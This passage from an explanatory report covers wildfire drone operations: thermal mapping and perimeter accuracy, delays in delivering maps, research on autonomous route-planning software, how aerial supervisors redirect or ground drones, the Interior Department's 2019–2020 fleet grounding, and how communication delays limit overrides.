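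Hills and wind both disrupt a flight plan. If a ridge rises 300 metres above the ground level assumed in the large drone's plan, the swath shrinks to 560 metres over the crest. The lines remain 545 metres apart, so the sidelap falls from 30% to less than 3%. Thurau therefore plans for the highest ground in the target area and accepts more overlap than necessary elsewhere.

Many mapping cameras take pictures at fixed time intervals, so wind changes the distance between pictures. With the thermal camera above, the large drone would need to take a picture every 3.7 seconds for 85% overlap in still air. Contract drones can fly in winds of up to 25 knots, according to NIFC's *Operational Considerations for CWN UAS* (2021). At that speed, a tailwind would reduce the overlap to 77% and a headwind would raise it to 93%. In a crosswind, the drone flies with its nose turned into the wind, so in extreme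 cases successive pictures overlap only at their corners. Someone who knows the local wind and terrain has to choose the direction of the flight lines.

### Placing the images on the ground

During the flight, software flies the drone along the planned lines and triggers the camera while the remote pilot supervises. In 2021, Thurau hoped that crews would become able to check in the air that the camera was firing and that the images had coordinates and enough overlap. A crew that discovers a problem with any of these only after landing may have to fly the mission again.

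After the flight, the specialist checks the images and removes those taken outside the target area or during climbs, descents or banked turns. Photogrammetry software then matches points in the remaining images and joins them into an orthomosaic, a single picture corrected to fit a map.

An orthomosaic may look right but be in the wrong place on the map. NIFC's *Basics of Processing Fire Imagery* (2019) warns that the image is only as accurate as the aircraft's GPS. At 1,070 metres, a one-degree error in the recorded camera angle also shifts a point directly below the drone by 19 metres, which could put a hot spot on the wrong side of a fireline.

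*Aerial Assistance System for Automated Firefighting during Turntable Ladder Operations* (2025) reports the same problem with a drone designed to assist fire-engine ladder crews. Satellite positioning was accurate enough to fly the drone but not to locate heat sources, so the software uses the satellite position as a first estimate and refines it by matching images. A data specialist can catch a large error more simply, by laying the orthomosaic over an existing aerial photograph and checking whether roads and streams line up.

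### Drawing the fire's edge

To trace the perimeter, the specialist compares thermal and visible orthomosaics. The thermal one gives a temperature for each pixel, and the visible one shows ground that has burned and gone cold. NIFC's *Manipulating Imagery in Arc* shows how to convert the thermal values to degrees Fahrenheit and lighten shaded slopes, where a burned edge is hard to see. The specialist then draws the perimeter by hand with mapping tools.

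A common reason thermal maps miss part of a fire is that some of the burned ground has gone cold. Firefighters call this ground "cold black". Grass burns out quickly, and by nightfall only the leading edge and patches of heavier fuel may still be hot. A perimeter drawn from heat alone would then be too small. For these fires, the USDA Forest Service guide recommends flying an aircraft with both visible and infrared cameras in the late afternoon or early evening.

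The opposite error is to mistake something else for fire. Sunlit rock can be hot enough to stand out in a thermal image. The ladder-drone researchers found that a person can also look as bright as a fire when the camera amplifies small temperature differences, so they changed the camera's settings. A specialist can often use the visible image to tell that a hot patch is bare rock.

Software can remove some false detections. *WildFireVQA* (2026), a set of wildfire images and questions for testing AI models, labels hot spots with a fixed rule based on pixel temperatures. It uses the drone's height and the camera's field of view to calculate how much ground a cluster of hot pixels covers, so the same rule works at different altitudes. A minimum size can eliminate a stray hot pixel, but not necessarily a broad slab of hot rock. *Thermal RGB Fusion for Micro-UAV Wildfire Perimeter Tracking with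 Minimal Comms* (2025) describes software that also uses edges in visible images to reject false detections, but tests it only in small simulations.

Smoke makes this comparison harder. Baydemir concludes that thermal cameras generally see through smoke better than visible-light cameras. Under thick smoke, a specialist may therefore have a usable thermal image but no clear visible image to check it against.

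In *Real-Time Wildfire Localization on the NASA Autonomous Modular Sensor using Deep Learning*, Ravan, Malek and colleagues (2026) automated the tracing of fires. They used images from 20 wildfire missions, with the fire marked by hand in the images. One neural network detects whether a small patch of an image contains fire. If it does, a second network marks the burning pixels.

The first network classified 96% of patches correctly. The combined system found 84% of the fire pixels. Its intersection over union was 74%, so the area marked by both people and software was 74% of the area marked by either. If the 84% and 74% figures come from the same pixels, about one in seven pixels that the software marked as fire was a false detection. The researchers measured the system against human markings, so the test would not reveal errors that people and software share. They present it as a tool for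 use alongside human interpreters for now, and hope to automate the whole process eventually.

In current practice, the data specialist is the main check on a map. Under NWCG's standards, the specialist verifies the drone's recorded position, camera angle, overlap and sensor settings. The specialist also watches for shadows and for thermal crossover, when objects and their background reach the same temperature and lose contrast. After delivery, the specialist asks the recipients whether the product suits them and refines it if necessary.

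Firefighters make the final check when they walk to a reported hot spot. If it turns out to be rock, they lose some time. Heat missing from the map is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to look for it.

### How quickly a map goes out of date

A map shows where the fire was when the drone passed over it. Suppose the front advances at half a kilometre an hour. If the map reaches the commander four hours after the flight, the front will be 2 kilometres beyond its mapped position. Some parts of the map will also be older than others, because the large drone in the table would need about two hours to cover 100 square kilometres. The front could move a kilometre in that time.

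Processing adds to the delay. Thurau (2021) estimates in *Call When Needed UAS and UASD Performance Metrics* that visible orthomosaics take about twice as long to deliver as the images take to collect. Thermal orthomosaics take three times the collection time by day but only a quarter of it at night, because daytime thermal images may have to be aligned together with the visible ones.

Thurau also logged a contract drone's work on the Crooked Creek fire in Montana in June 2021. Fire managers ordered the drone on 18 June, and the team checked in three days later. A technical fault ended the first day's flying, and bad weather cut short the second. The drone photographed the whole fire on 24 June between 13:30 and 15:00. If that flight covered all 22,500 acres of the finished map, it mapped about 61 square kilometres an hour, somewhat more than the large drone in the table.

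The crew then had to transport the data, so processing did not start until 19:00. The specialist had an updated perimeter and an orthomosaic by 23:00, but did not hand over the orthomosaic until 08:00 the next day, after the morning briefing. Processing took four of the 17 hours between the last image and delivery. By then, nearly a week after the order, the fire was smouldering and the map was of limited use.

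The team did worse on the larger Robertson Draw fire nearby. The team mapped nearly 60,000 acres, but a faulty thermal camera pushed processing beyond 16 hours, and the maps were again too late for the next day's briefing. Division commanders still found the detailed images helpful for judging how well retardant drops had worked.

Contractors report faster results. According to UAS Wildland Fire Cooperative's *Uncrewed Aerial System (UAS) Infrared Mapping*, a quadcopter crew in Oregon flew more than 2,000 acres of the Cutoff fire in one night and had a map ready before the morning briefing. Covering that area at the small drone's rate in the table would take more than eight and a half hours, so the crew either flew most of the night or used a faster flight plan. On Oregon's Tyee Ridge Complex fire, weather, mechanical problems and duty limits kept the crewed infrared aircraft away for six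 shifts, while the company's drones could still operate.

Live video can shorten the wait further, if the radio link can carry it. Esri reports that on four fires in 2022, Overwatch Aero's drones streamed video matched to map coordinates, which data specialists used to update the perimeter in near real time. During one 2022 fire, the incident commander took more than 400 firefighters off a night shift while a drone monitored the fire. Esri makes the mapping software and counts Overwatch Aero as a partner, so it is describing its own product. Neither Esri's account, the Oregon group's nor Thurau's log includes a measured distance between the mapped edge and the real one, so the evidence from these fires is mostly about speed.

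A commander may want to redirect a mapping drone to a part of the fire that has changed. Thurau notes in a training presentation that the target area can change during a flight as the fire or the commander's priorities change. Redirecting the drone leaves mapping lines unfinished, so someone has to decide whether an immediate look at one flank is worth a gap in the map. Thurau describes mapping missions as "hijacked" by requests for live surveillance, and prefers a stabilised camera because its images are more likely to be useful afterwards.

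Knowing how fast the fire's edge is moving would help with that decision. Ford, Kim and colleagues built a small drone with an infrared sensor to measure its speed, and flew it at a prescribed burn in hilly forest in Ohio (*Wildland Fire Rate of Spread Estimation Using an Autonomous Unmanned Aerial System*).

### Software that chooses the route

Researchers are also trying to make drones follow a changing fire without waiting for a new flight plan. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Exploration in Wildfire Response*, Chandra and Ng (2026) trained simulated drones by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones earn rewards. A neural network called the actor proposes a move, the program creates several variations on it, and critic networks estimate the long-term reward of each. The drones earn rewards for keeping a suitable distance from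 the fire, finding new fires and visiting areas they have not checked recently, and lose rewards for collisions, wasted energy and staying near the edge of the map.

The simulation put two drones in a box measuring 20 by 10 by 10 units and represented fires as upright cylinders. Over 1,000 training episodes, the drones' average distance from the nearest fire fell from 7.5 units to about 1. From around episode 400, they succeeded nearly every time.

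To succeed, a drone only had to detect a fire and avoid crashing for 300 steps. When Chandra and Ng tested the trained software, it found an average of 3.1 out of eight fires in a line and 2.5 out of five scattered fires, which would be a poor basis for a perimeter map.

The task was also easier than real mapping because the software received the coordinates of visible fires instead of having to recognise them in images. Chandra and Ng acknowledge that they left out wind, uneven terrain, sensor noise and communication delays. Their training results come from a single run.

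A person still influences where such a drone goes by choosing its rewards. In the test with one fire, without the bonus for discovering fires, the drones visited about 200 map squares instead of 180 but found an average of only 0.6 fires instead of 1.

*A Risk-Aware UAV-Edge Service Framework for Wildfire Monitoring and Emergency Response* (Huang, Wang and Buyya, 2026) describes a planner for drone patrols that look for new fires. The drones fly loops over a forest, collect readings from ground sensors and carry them to nearby computers, called edge nodes, that run fire-detection software. The planner uses conventional optimisation. It groups the sensors, assigns each group to an edge node and draws a loop, then reverses any section of the loop where doing so shortens it. It adds drones until each can complete its loop within an hour on one battery.

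The planner is meant to favour places with a history of fires. One part of the method shortens a fire-prone sensor's calculated distance to every group centre by the same proportion. The nearest centre stays the same, so this part cannot favour those places. Any advantage must come from the way the planner pulls the centres towards fire-prone sensors.

The researchers simulated 100 square kilometres of forest with 200 sensors and five edge nodes. Their method needed 11 drones and took an average of 288 seconds to collect and process a reading. The fastest of three alternative methods took 978 seconds and needed 16 drones. Most of the delay is the wait for a drone to come round. The 11 loops average 10.4 kilometres, which takes nearly 12 minutes at the simulated speed of 15 metres a second.

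If a sensor detects a possible fire, the software diverts the drone that can collect the reading and reach an edge node with the shortest detour. The drone then rejoins its loop at the nearest point. Diverting a drone cut the time to collect and process these emergency readings from 323 seconds to 233, within the 300-second deadline. However, all five test emergencies were at sensors with many past fires, which the planner is supposed to favour. A fire in a less expected place might take longer to confirm.

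The simulated drones fly at a constant speed, and Huang and colleagues leave wind, other weather and thermal cameras for later work. Neither their simulation nor Chandra and Ng's includes helicopters, airtankers or an aerial supervisor. Huang and colleagues' software diverts a drone as soon as a sensor raises an alarm, but at an American wildfire, the crew would first have to radio for a new clearance if the drone needed to leave its assigned airspace. A supervisor busy with airtankers could take much of those 300 seconds to answer.

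## Redirecting and grounding a drone in flight

The aerial supervisor can change a drone's clearance after it takes off. A supervisor who needs room for an airtanker might tell the remote pilot to descend, wait behind a ridge or land. Under the National Wildfire Coordinating Group's 2024 standards, the pilot has to comply and should be ready for instructions that differ from the sample radio scripts.

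### Who gives the order and how it reaches the drone

The incident commander may also end a mission or have the drone film a different flank. The drone manager watches the aircraft's altitude and its distance from virtual fences and other aircraft, and can tell the pilot to turn back. When a drone is dropping incendiary spheres, a firing boss stands beside the pilot and points to places on the control screen. If any of them want the drone to leave its assigned airspace, the pilot must first get a new clearance.

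In the usual American arrangement, the aerial supervisor gives the order to the remote pilot, who redirects or lands the drone. The supervisor probably cannot see a small drone, so the pilot also has to report when it has moved or landed. The supervisor cannot safely send a helicopter into the same airspace until then.

At a remote centre, the operator who watches the drone's position could also command it directly. In the demonstration Sweet described, guests did something similar when they set a Black Hawk's mission on a tablet. An operator who spots a conflict on the screen can act without radioing anyone. But if the aerial supervisor spots it, the warning has to reach the centre from the fire before the operator can send a command back, and transmission delays slow both messages. The operator also cannot hear an approaching helicopter, which a pilot on the fireline might hear. A centre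 therefore still needs a dependable voice channel to the supervisor, and a rule about who controls the drone, so that two people do not send it conflicting commands.

Nobody working on the fire can command a private drone that strays into the area, so the aerial supervisor moves the firefighting aircraft away from it while dispatchers ask the police to find its operator.

### What each command does

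When a pilot gives a drone a new waypoint, it usually flies there in a straight line. Over a fire, that line may cross a ridge, a smoke column or a division where helicopters are dropping water. For example, a drone flying 120 metres above its launch point in a canyon will hit a ridge that rises 150 metres above that point if it is sent straight across, unless it can detect the ground and climb. The pilot may need to add a waypoint that takes it around the ridge.

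Hovering keeps a multirotor in one place while the supervisor resolves a traffic conflict, but it drains the battery. A five-minute wait uses a quarter of a 20-minute flight, and the drone must keep enough charge to get home. Most fixed-wing drones cannot hover, so they circle. At 25 metres a second and a 20-degree bank, the circle is about 350 metres across, and the supervisor has to keep all of it clear.

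Changing altitude is often the quickest way to separate two aircraft, but it can move the drone into a layer used by other aircraft. A large mapping drone sent down from its working altitude enters the crowded layers below, so leaving it where it is may be safer. A small drone that climbs away from a helicopter may meet a lead plane.

A return command sends the drone back to a stored landing point. Many small models first climb to a preset height to clear obstacles, which could take them into a helicopter's path. The straight line home may also differ from the route the supervisor wants. The coordinating group's standards require a drone leaving the incident's airspace to follow its assigned departure route and altitude, so the pilot may have to steer it back by hand. The landing point may have become unsafe if the fire or the crew has moved since take-off.

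An order to land immediately clears the air faster because the drone comes straight down, but it could come down on trees, flames or firefighters. The coordinating group recommends landing as soon as possible in many emergencies, and tells pilots to consider people's safety before trying to save the aircraft.

Some drones also let the pilot stop the motors in flight, which makes a multirotor fall. Ignoring air resistance, it would reach the ground from 120 metres in about five seconds, and if it had been flying at 10 metres a second, it could land up to 50 metres farther on. It might hit someone, and its battery might start a new fire. The group's emergency procedures do not mention this command. It makes sense only when a drone does not respond to any other command and is about to hit something, and that collision would do more harm than the fall.

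A drone carrying incendiary spheres needs an order to stop dropping them before it is redirected or grounded. If it changes course while still dropping them, it could light vegetation on the wrong side of the fireline. The firing boss and the pilot therefore use a fixed sequence of calls: prepare to fire, start firing, prepare to stop, stop firing.

### Giving way and refusing a flight

A drone must give way to crewed aircraft even if no one orders it to move. Waiting for the aerial supervisor to notice a conflict would waste time, and a small fire may not have a supervisor.

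The pilot has the right to decline a hazardous mission, even if the incident commander badly wants a map. But the coordinating group asks crews to consider the danger to people if the flight does not happen. Without a heat map, firefighters may have to search burned ground on foot.

This right lets a pilot keep a drone on the ground, but not in the air after the supervisor has ordered it down. A pilot who cannot comply with a clearance before take-off can choose not to launch. There is no such safe default in flight. If the supervisor assigns an altitude that would put the drone into a hillside, the pilot has to say so at once, propose an alternative and keep clear of crewed aircraft in the meantime.

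### A helicopter arrives during a flight

Suppose a small drone is working alone, 1.5 kilometres from its launch point, when a helicopter pilot calls from 12 nautical miles away, at the outer ring of the Fire Traffic Area. The helicopter is flying at 120 knots straight towards the launch point and will reach it in 360 seconds.

The drone pilot needs about 30 seconds for the radio exchange. The drone then takes 150 seconds to fly back at 10 metres a second and 40 seconds to descend, for a total of 220 seconds. It lands 140 seconds before the helicopter arrives. These speeds and times are illustrative, and a small change in them can eliminate the margin.

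| Situation | Helicopter arrives | Drone lands | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call at 12 nautical miles | 360 s | 220 s | 140 s |
| First call at 7 nautical miles | 210 s | 220 s | −10 s |
| First call at 12 nautical miles, drone facing a 5 m/s headwind | 360 s | 370 s | −10 s |

The helicopter pilot has to call from at least 7.3 nautical miles away for the drone to land in time. The inner ring is at 7 nautical miles, so a call made there is too late. A firefighting pilot who first calls at the ring can wait outside it until the drone has landed, but a medical or police helicopter could keep coming.

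The drone pilot can save time by turning the drone back as soon as the helicopter pilot calls, without waiting for the radio exchange to end. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *NWCG Incident Position Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Pilot* (2025) has the pilot return the drone to its home location until the two pilots have made contact and agreed on separation. A drone that turns back at the call lands 190 seconds later, 20 seconds before a helicopter that called from 7 miles away arrives.

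Landing the drone where it is would be faster still. If there was a clear spot below, the drone would be down 70 seconds after the call, including the radio exchange. The pilot could also move the drone to a different division, or agree with the helicopter pilot to fly at different heights.

The coordinating group's sample exchange for this situation combines two of these methods. A helicopter pilot calls from 12 miles out. The drone pilot gives the altimeter setting and reports working at or below 2,500 feet in Division B. The helicopter pilot replies that the helicopter will stay at 3,500 feet on the way to the same division for bucket work. That leaves 1,000 feet between them, but the helicopter will soon have to descend to drop water, so the drone pilot returns to a named point and lands.

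### Grounding the Interior Department's fleet

An agency can also ground every drone it owns. The order does not depend on the control link because it keeps drones from taking off. The reason may be safety, as in a 2025 pause after communication failures, or where the drones came from, as when the Interior Department stopped most of its drone flights in 2019.

On 30 October 2019, leaders of the Department of the Interior told its bureaus by email to stop all non-emergency drone flights, according to *Federal Lands* (2024), a Government Accountability Office audit of the policy. Interior Secretary David Bernhardt followed this with a formal order, *Temporary Cessation of Non-Emergency Unmanned Aircraft Systems Fleet Operations* (2020), on 29 January 2020.

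Bernhardt gave two main reasons. The first was cybersecurity, since the department's drones collected information about energy, transport and defence infrastructure, some of which might be valuable to foreign governments. The second was that he wanted the department's purchases to support the country's ability to make small drones, which the president had determined in June 2019 to be essential to national defence.

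The order targeted drones made by designated foreign-owned companies or containing designated foreign parts. In practice it covered the department's entire fleet, because officials considered every drone in it noncompliant.

The Interior Department's grounding of drones exempted firefighting from the start, along with prescribed burns and other work to prevent fires, search and rescue, responses to emergencies that threatened people or property, and training for any of these. Claims Journal's *Interior Department Grounds Chinese-Made Drones, Citing Security Fears* (2020) reported that the department had made exceptions for at least 12 fire and flood flights between October and late January. The department still required all operators to report their emergency operations, as Branum (2021) recalled in *UAS Flights for Emergency Operations and Training*.

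The department loosened the restrictions in stages. In October 2020, Bernhardt exempted "Blue" drones, models that the Defense Department had vetted for security, from approval and reporting (Department of the Interior, *Important Update on Secretary's Order 3379 and Blue Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2020). In March 2021, the department widened its definition of emergency work to include studies of natural hazards such as floods and volcanoes. In May 2021, it concluded in a review that its security measures were sufficient and that it flew mostly over public land of little interest to spies, but it did not let the existing drones resume ordinary work until October 2022.

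### How far the order explains the fall in flights

Flights by the Department of the Interior's fleet fell 74%, from 10,620 in fiscal 2019 to 2,764 in fiscal 2020, according to its Office of Aviation Services. The restrictions covered 11 of the 12 months of fiscal 2020, which ran from October 2019 to September 2020.

The Department of the Interior's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Program 2020 Use Report* has higher totals, partly because it includes some Forest Service flights. It also shows which kinds of flying disappeared.

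| Type of flight | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020 | Flights lost | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents, including fires and floods | 2,517 | 2,051 | 466 | 6% |
| Training | 3,725 | 975 | 2,750 | 35% |
| Other work, such as mapping and science | 5,200 | 595 | 4,605 | 59% |
| Total | 11,441 | 3,621 | 7,820 | 100% |

The figure of 595 comes from subtracting the 975 training flights from the 1,570 non-incident flights the report lists for 2020. The report's total for that year adds up only if the 1,570 includes the training flights. The 2019 categories add up to one flight more than the published total.

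About 94% of the lost flights were therefore training or non-incident work, which the order largely stopped. The timing also suggests that the order caused the drop in flights. Pilots made more flights in October 2019 than in any previous October, then none in December, months before the pandemic disrupted work in the United States. Before the lockdowns, the department also cancelled 19 of its 21 basic pilot courses because of the order. It had expected about 248 new pilots to graduate that year, but only 24 did.

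The pandemic probably accounts for some of the fall after March 2020. The Bureau of Land Management's *BLM Unmanned Program* cites both the order and COVID-19 precautions as reasons for reduced flying and training in fiscal 2020 and 2021. GAO also cautions that the change in flights does not measure the policy's precise effect. The department's report wrongly attributes a small dip between July and September 2019 to the order, which did not yet exist. The order is still the best explanation for most of the fall, though nobody has separated its share from the pandemic's.

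### The effect on fire work

Fire flights fell 21%, from 2,389 to 1,887, even though 2020 was one of the country's worst fire years. Other flying fell much more. A shortage of qualified pilots may have contributed to the drop in fire flights. More than a hundred Department of the Interior pilots had let their required practice lapse, which the department attributes to both the order and the pandemic.

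The exemption kept important missions going. On the Pine Gulch fire in Colorado, Bureau of Land Management crews made 161 flights and dropped more than 58,000 incendiary spheres, working at night to help contain what was then the largest fire in the state's history. Contractors' large drones flew 285 hours in fiscal 2020, up from 77 in 2019. Fire crews were relying heavily on the kind of equipment the order was meant to phase out. One Chinese-made model, the DJI Matrice 600 Pro, made nearly half of the department's flights in 2020.

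The ban on buying such drones did more lasting harm to fire work than the grounding. In an internal memo, officials estimated that by the end of 2020 the department would complete only 28% of the controlled burning it could have done with the drones it had planned to buy, DroneXL (2020) reported, citing the *Financial Times*. The officials wrote that refusing to buy ignition drones "directly transfers risk to firefighters", according to Futurism, because crews would have to use crewed aircraft instead. They were arguing for more drones, but later events support their concern about crewed aircraft. Officials at the Bureau of Land Management and the National Park Service told GAO that their shrinking drone fleets had led them to use helicopters for some ignition work. National Park Service officials pointed out that this puts three people in an aircraft close to the ground, sometimes in poor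 visibility.

The shortage outlasted the grounding at the Bureau of Land Management. The bureau's drone flights fell from 3,643 in fiscal 2019 to 1,095 in 2020, and kept falling to 528 in 2023, the first fiscal year after the grounding ended. By then most of its drones were near the end of their three-to-five-year working lives. National Park Service flights, by contrast, passed their 2019 level in 2022, which officials attributed to heavy fire seasons.

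The replacement drones were expensive and at first unreliable. The department paid an average of about $2,600 per drone from 2017 to 2020 and more than $15,000 in 2023, adjusted for inflation. The price of a fully equipped ignition drone rose from about $52,000 in 2019 to $86,000 in 2024, and the newer version still had one noncompliant part. In early tests, propeller problems made some compliant models crash abruptly. Officials said they had found more reliable models by early 2024.

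### The rules that apply now

Congress has since put similar restrictions into law. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 generally bars federal agencies from buying certain foreign-made drones and, starting in December 2025, from flying them. Both bans end in December 2028. Agencies may still buy and fly these drones as needed for wildfire management or search and rescue, after consulting the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Interior Department completed that consultation and invoked the exemption in February 2024.

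The law allows an older Chinese-made drone to map a wildfire but generally not to survey wildlife. Although fire managers have permission to buy more, an Interior official told GAO that the department was reluctant to buy the cheaper foreign models even for fires, because Congress might ban those as well.

The department now does most of its flying with the American-made Skydio X10. Two DJI models, the Matrice 600 Pro and the Mavic Pro, made 683 flights in fiscal 2025, about 9% of the total. Those flights came before the ban on operation took effect. The same drones can now fly only on wildfire or rescue missions, or under another exemption.

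## How distance, terrain and delay limit an override

When someone orders a drone to stop, turn or land, it stays on its old course until the command reaches it and takes effect. At 20 metres a second, it travels 10 metres during a half-second delay and 600 metres during a 30-second exchange by radio. If a ridge blocks the control link, the command does not reach the drone.

### Adding up the delay

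The delay starts before anyone notices the hazard, because it takes time to capture the picture, compress it and send it to a screen. Someone then has to recognise the hazard and decide what to do. If that person is not the remote pilot, they have to give the pilot the order by voice. The pilot enters the command, the link carries it to the drone, and the drone slows down or turns.

The table adds up these steps for a multirotor that is flying at 20 metres a second and has to stop. In one case, the remote pilot spots the hazard in the drone's video. In the other, someone at the incident command post spots it in the same video and radios the pilot. The times are illustrative.

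| Step | Pilot spots the hazard | Command post spots the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and video link | 0.3 s (6 m) | 0.3 s (6 m) |
| Recognising the hazard | 1 s (20 m) | 1 s (20 m) |
| Deciding and entering the command | 2 s (40 m) | 2 s (40 m) |
| Voice relay | None | 30 s (600 m) |
| Sending the command | 0.2 s (4 m) | 0.2 s (4 m) |
| Braking to a hover | 5 s (50 m) | 5 s (50 m) |
| Total | 8.5 s (120 m) | 38.5 s (720 m) |

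The drone travels 50 metres in the last five seconds, rather than 100, because it is slowing down. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air. At 25 metres a second in a 20-degree bank, it would move another 175 metres forward before it started to head back.

The video and command links together add half a second of delay in both cases. Eliminating that delay would shorten the distance the drone flies before an override takes effect by only 10 metres, while removing the voice relay would shorten it by 600 metres.

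### Whether people or networks cause most of the delay

In June 2025, AURA Network Systems, which runs a ground radio network for drones, timed voice signals between a pilot's station in North Dakota and a drone several miles away. The signals took an average of 152 milliseconds to reach the drone and 170 to come back, according to the company's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems' Use of Command and Control (C2) Link Relay*. The industry standard allows an average of 198 milliseconds.

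In one simulation, drone pilots took an average of 2.5 seconds to start answering a controller, even though they had no other tasks (Vu, Strybel and colleagues, *Air Traffic Controller Performance and Acceptability of Multiple UAS*). That is 16 times as long as AURA's link took to reach the drone. Pilots of crewed aircraft took an average of 3.3 seconds to respond to an instruction to turn, according to earlier research cited in *Effects of Unmanned Aircraft Voice Communication Delay on En Route Air Traffic* (Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues, 2022).

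Vu and colleagues describe a way to time a pilot's response to a controller in stages, from the spoken reply through the pilot's first control input and the aircraft's reaction to the moment the controller can see the manoeuvre on radar. In simulations of an early version of ACAS Xu, collision-avoidance software for drones, remote pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond to guidance on staying clear of other aircraft, including the time spent coordinating with air traffic control. In a separate simulation, pilots met a five-second limit for responding to more urgent collision alerts, which a pilot may obey without asking permission first. Coordination therefore probably accounted for much of the 17 seconds.

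Better displays can shorten the human part of the delay. In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues had 12 military drone pilots fly a simulated Reaper past aircraft on conflicting courses. Pilots responded faster overall when the display predicted where the two aircraft would come closest and recommended a manoeuvre. Moving the traffic display onto the pilot's main map made no significant difference.

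Voice delay can waste more time than the delay itself, because people start talking over one another and have to repeat themselves. Hayashi and colleagues tested this with eight retired air traffic controllers and eight remote pilots. A simulated cargo drone flew through Californian airspace while radio calls between its pilot and the controller arrived 0.4, 0.9 or 2 seconds late in each direction. With the 2-second delay, more transmissions overlapped and more of the drone's traffic alerts escalated. The controllers' workload increased only when that delay coincided with heavy traffic (16 to 22 other aircraft).

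A pilot at a remote centre may have to send their voice through the drone, as AURA's testers did. In a test with easily confused words, listeners at the pilot's end correctly identified only 68% of the words sent from the controller's radio. Repeating one misheard altitude could take several seconds, far longer than the link's 170-millisecond delay. A fireline crew mostly avoids this problem because its handheld radios reach the aerial supervisor directly.

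Controllers may also adapt to slow replies in ways that disrupt other aircraft. In an experiment by Vu and colleagues, eight controllers handled up to four drones whose pilots' replies reached them 1.5 seconds late. The controllers rated the replies as acceptable, but said they generally moved other traffic around the drones rather than deal with the drones themselves. An aerial supervisor who did the same at a wildfire would redirect helicopters to make room for a camera drone.

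These experiments used air traffic controllers, so the exact times may not apply at a fire, but the difference is large enough to conclude that people cause most of the delay when the link is working.

### Steering and supervising under delay

A half-second delay matters more to a pilot who steers by hand, because the pilot watches the result of each correction before making the next. If the picture is delayed, the pilot may correct an error that has already changed and push the drone too far the other way. Pilots usually compensate by slowing down.

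Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, measured how delay affects people controlling a simulated ground robot. Ten volunteers steered it along a route with a joystick while the software delayed their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. Both speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The volunteers' brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a way that earlier research associates with greater mental effort.

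Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in driving performance between delays of 400 and 500 milliseconds, and suggest 400 as the maximum allowable delay. That limit seems generous. Ten people are too few to establish that performance stops getting worse after 400 milliseconds, and participants were already driving more slowly and less accurately at that delay. A drone pilot also has to control height and cope with wind.

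Steering depends on the round-trip delay, from moving the stick to seeing the result. AURA's two averages add up to 322 milliseconds, which is beyond the range where Chen and colleagues' volunteers began to struggle, and video compression would add more. Delay is also a problem when people use headsets. *Towards Massive Interaction with Generalist Robotics* (2024), a review of robots that people control through virtual- or augmented-reality equipment, found that only 28% of studies explicitly analysed delay. Most of the delays they reported were between 200 and 400 milliseconds.

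A pilot can work out a safe steering speed by dividing the distance the drone may move before a correction takes effect by the round-trip delay. If that distance is 2 metres, a delay of 0.3 seconds allows 6.7 metres a second, while a delay of 1.44 seconds allows only 1.4 metres a second, about walking pace. These limits don't account for the pilot's reaction time.

Waypoint control tolerates much more delay because the drone makes the small corrections itself. The autopilot compares the drone's position with the route many times a second, without sending anything over the link. If a new waypoint arrives half a second late, a drone flying at 20 metres a second starts its turn 10 metres late but can then follow the new route accurately. With a 2-second delay, it starts 40 metres late, which may be acceptable over open forest but not beside a cliff.

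Space robotics uses a similar approach. The review of headset systems describes work by McHenry and colleagues on a system that could cope with the signal delay between the Earth and the Moon because the operator and the robot did not have to act at the same time.

A supervisor using waypoints notices a hazard no sooner than a pilot steering the drone directly, and may notice it later because the work demands less attention. The drone's position on the map is also slightly out of date. An emergency stop command is subject to the full delay, so a drone that flies close to obstacles needs onboard sensors and software that can stop it without a command.

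### Comparing the links

Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild*, compared cellular and satellite links by measuring Verizon's LTE network and Starlink's low-orbit satellite service at the same time on the same drone. They flew it in a semi-rural area in September and December 2025. Across their wider set of tests, drones flew up to 160 metres above the ground.

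The cellular and low-orbit rows below use their results. The ground-network figures are AURA's. The geostationary delay is an estimate by the aviation standards body RTCA, which Hayashi and colleagues cite. The direct-radio range is the manufacturer's figure for the Skydio X10.

| Link | Range | Delay | Capacity | Typical cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Up to 12 km in ideal conditions | Almost no travel time, but processing adds some | Live video | Hills, trees, buildings |
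| Relay or mesh radio | Extends past a ridge or over several hops | Grows with each hop | Often falls with each hop | A relay lands, moves or loses power |
| Ground radio network | Area around its towers | 152 ms to the drone, 170 ms back | Tested with voice | Terrain, or failure of a tower or its connection |
| Cellular (LTE) | Area with coverage | Round trip under 150 ms in about 80% of tests | To the drone, over 5 Mbps in 95% of tests | Weak coverage, interference, a busy network |
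| Low-orbit satellite | Wide, with open sky | Round trip under 50 ms in 95% of tests | To the drone, over 25 Mbps in 95% of tests | Blocked sky or a badly tilted antenna |
| Geostationary satellite | Wide, with a clear view of one point in the sky | About 720 ms one way | Depends on the service | An obstacle between the antenna and the satellite |

The capacities in the table are for data going to the drone, and commands need very little capacity. Video comes from the drone, and Starlink lost its advantage in that direction. On both networks, about 65% of the tests from the drone were below 5 megabits a second. A high-definition video stream typically needs a few megabits a second, so either link could easily carry a pilot's commands while the picture froze or blurred.

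Distance explains much of the difference between the two kinds of satellite. A geostationary satellite is 35,786 kilometres above the equator, where it keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. A command has to go up to the satellite and down to the drone:

minimum one-way delay = 2 × 35,786 km ÷ 299,792 km/s = 0.239 seconds

This minimum applies directly below the satellite, and the path is longer everywhere else. RTCA's estimate of 720 milliseconds is three times this minimum because processing and ground equipment also take time. A round trip takes at least 477 milliseconds, so better equipment could not bring it below the 400-millisecond limit that Chen and colleagues suggest for steering.

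Starlink's satellites are only about 550 kilometres up, so the same calculation gives 3.7 milliseconds one way and 7.3 for a round trip. In Chintareddy and colleagues' December flight, round trips took 20 to 30 milliseconds, roughly three to four times the minimum. The extra time comes from slanting paths, ground stations, the internet and processing. The satellite link was still faster than the cellular one.

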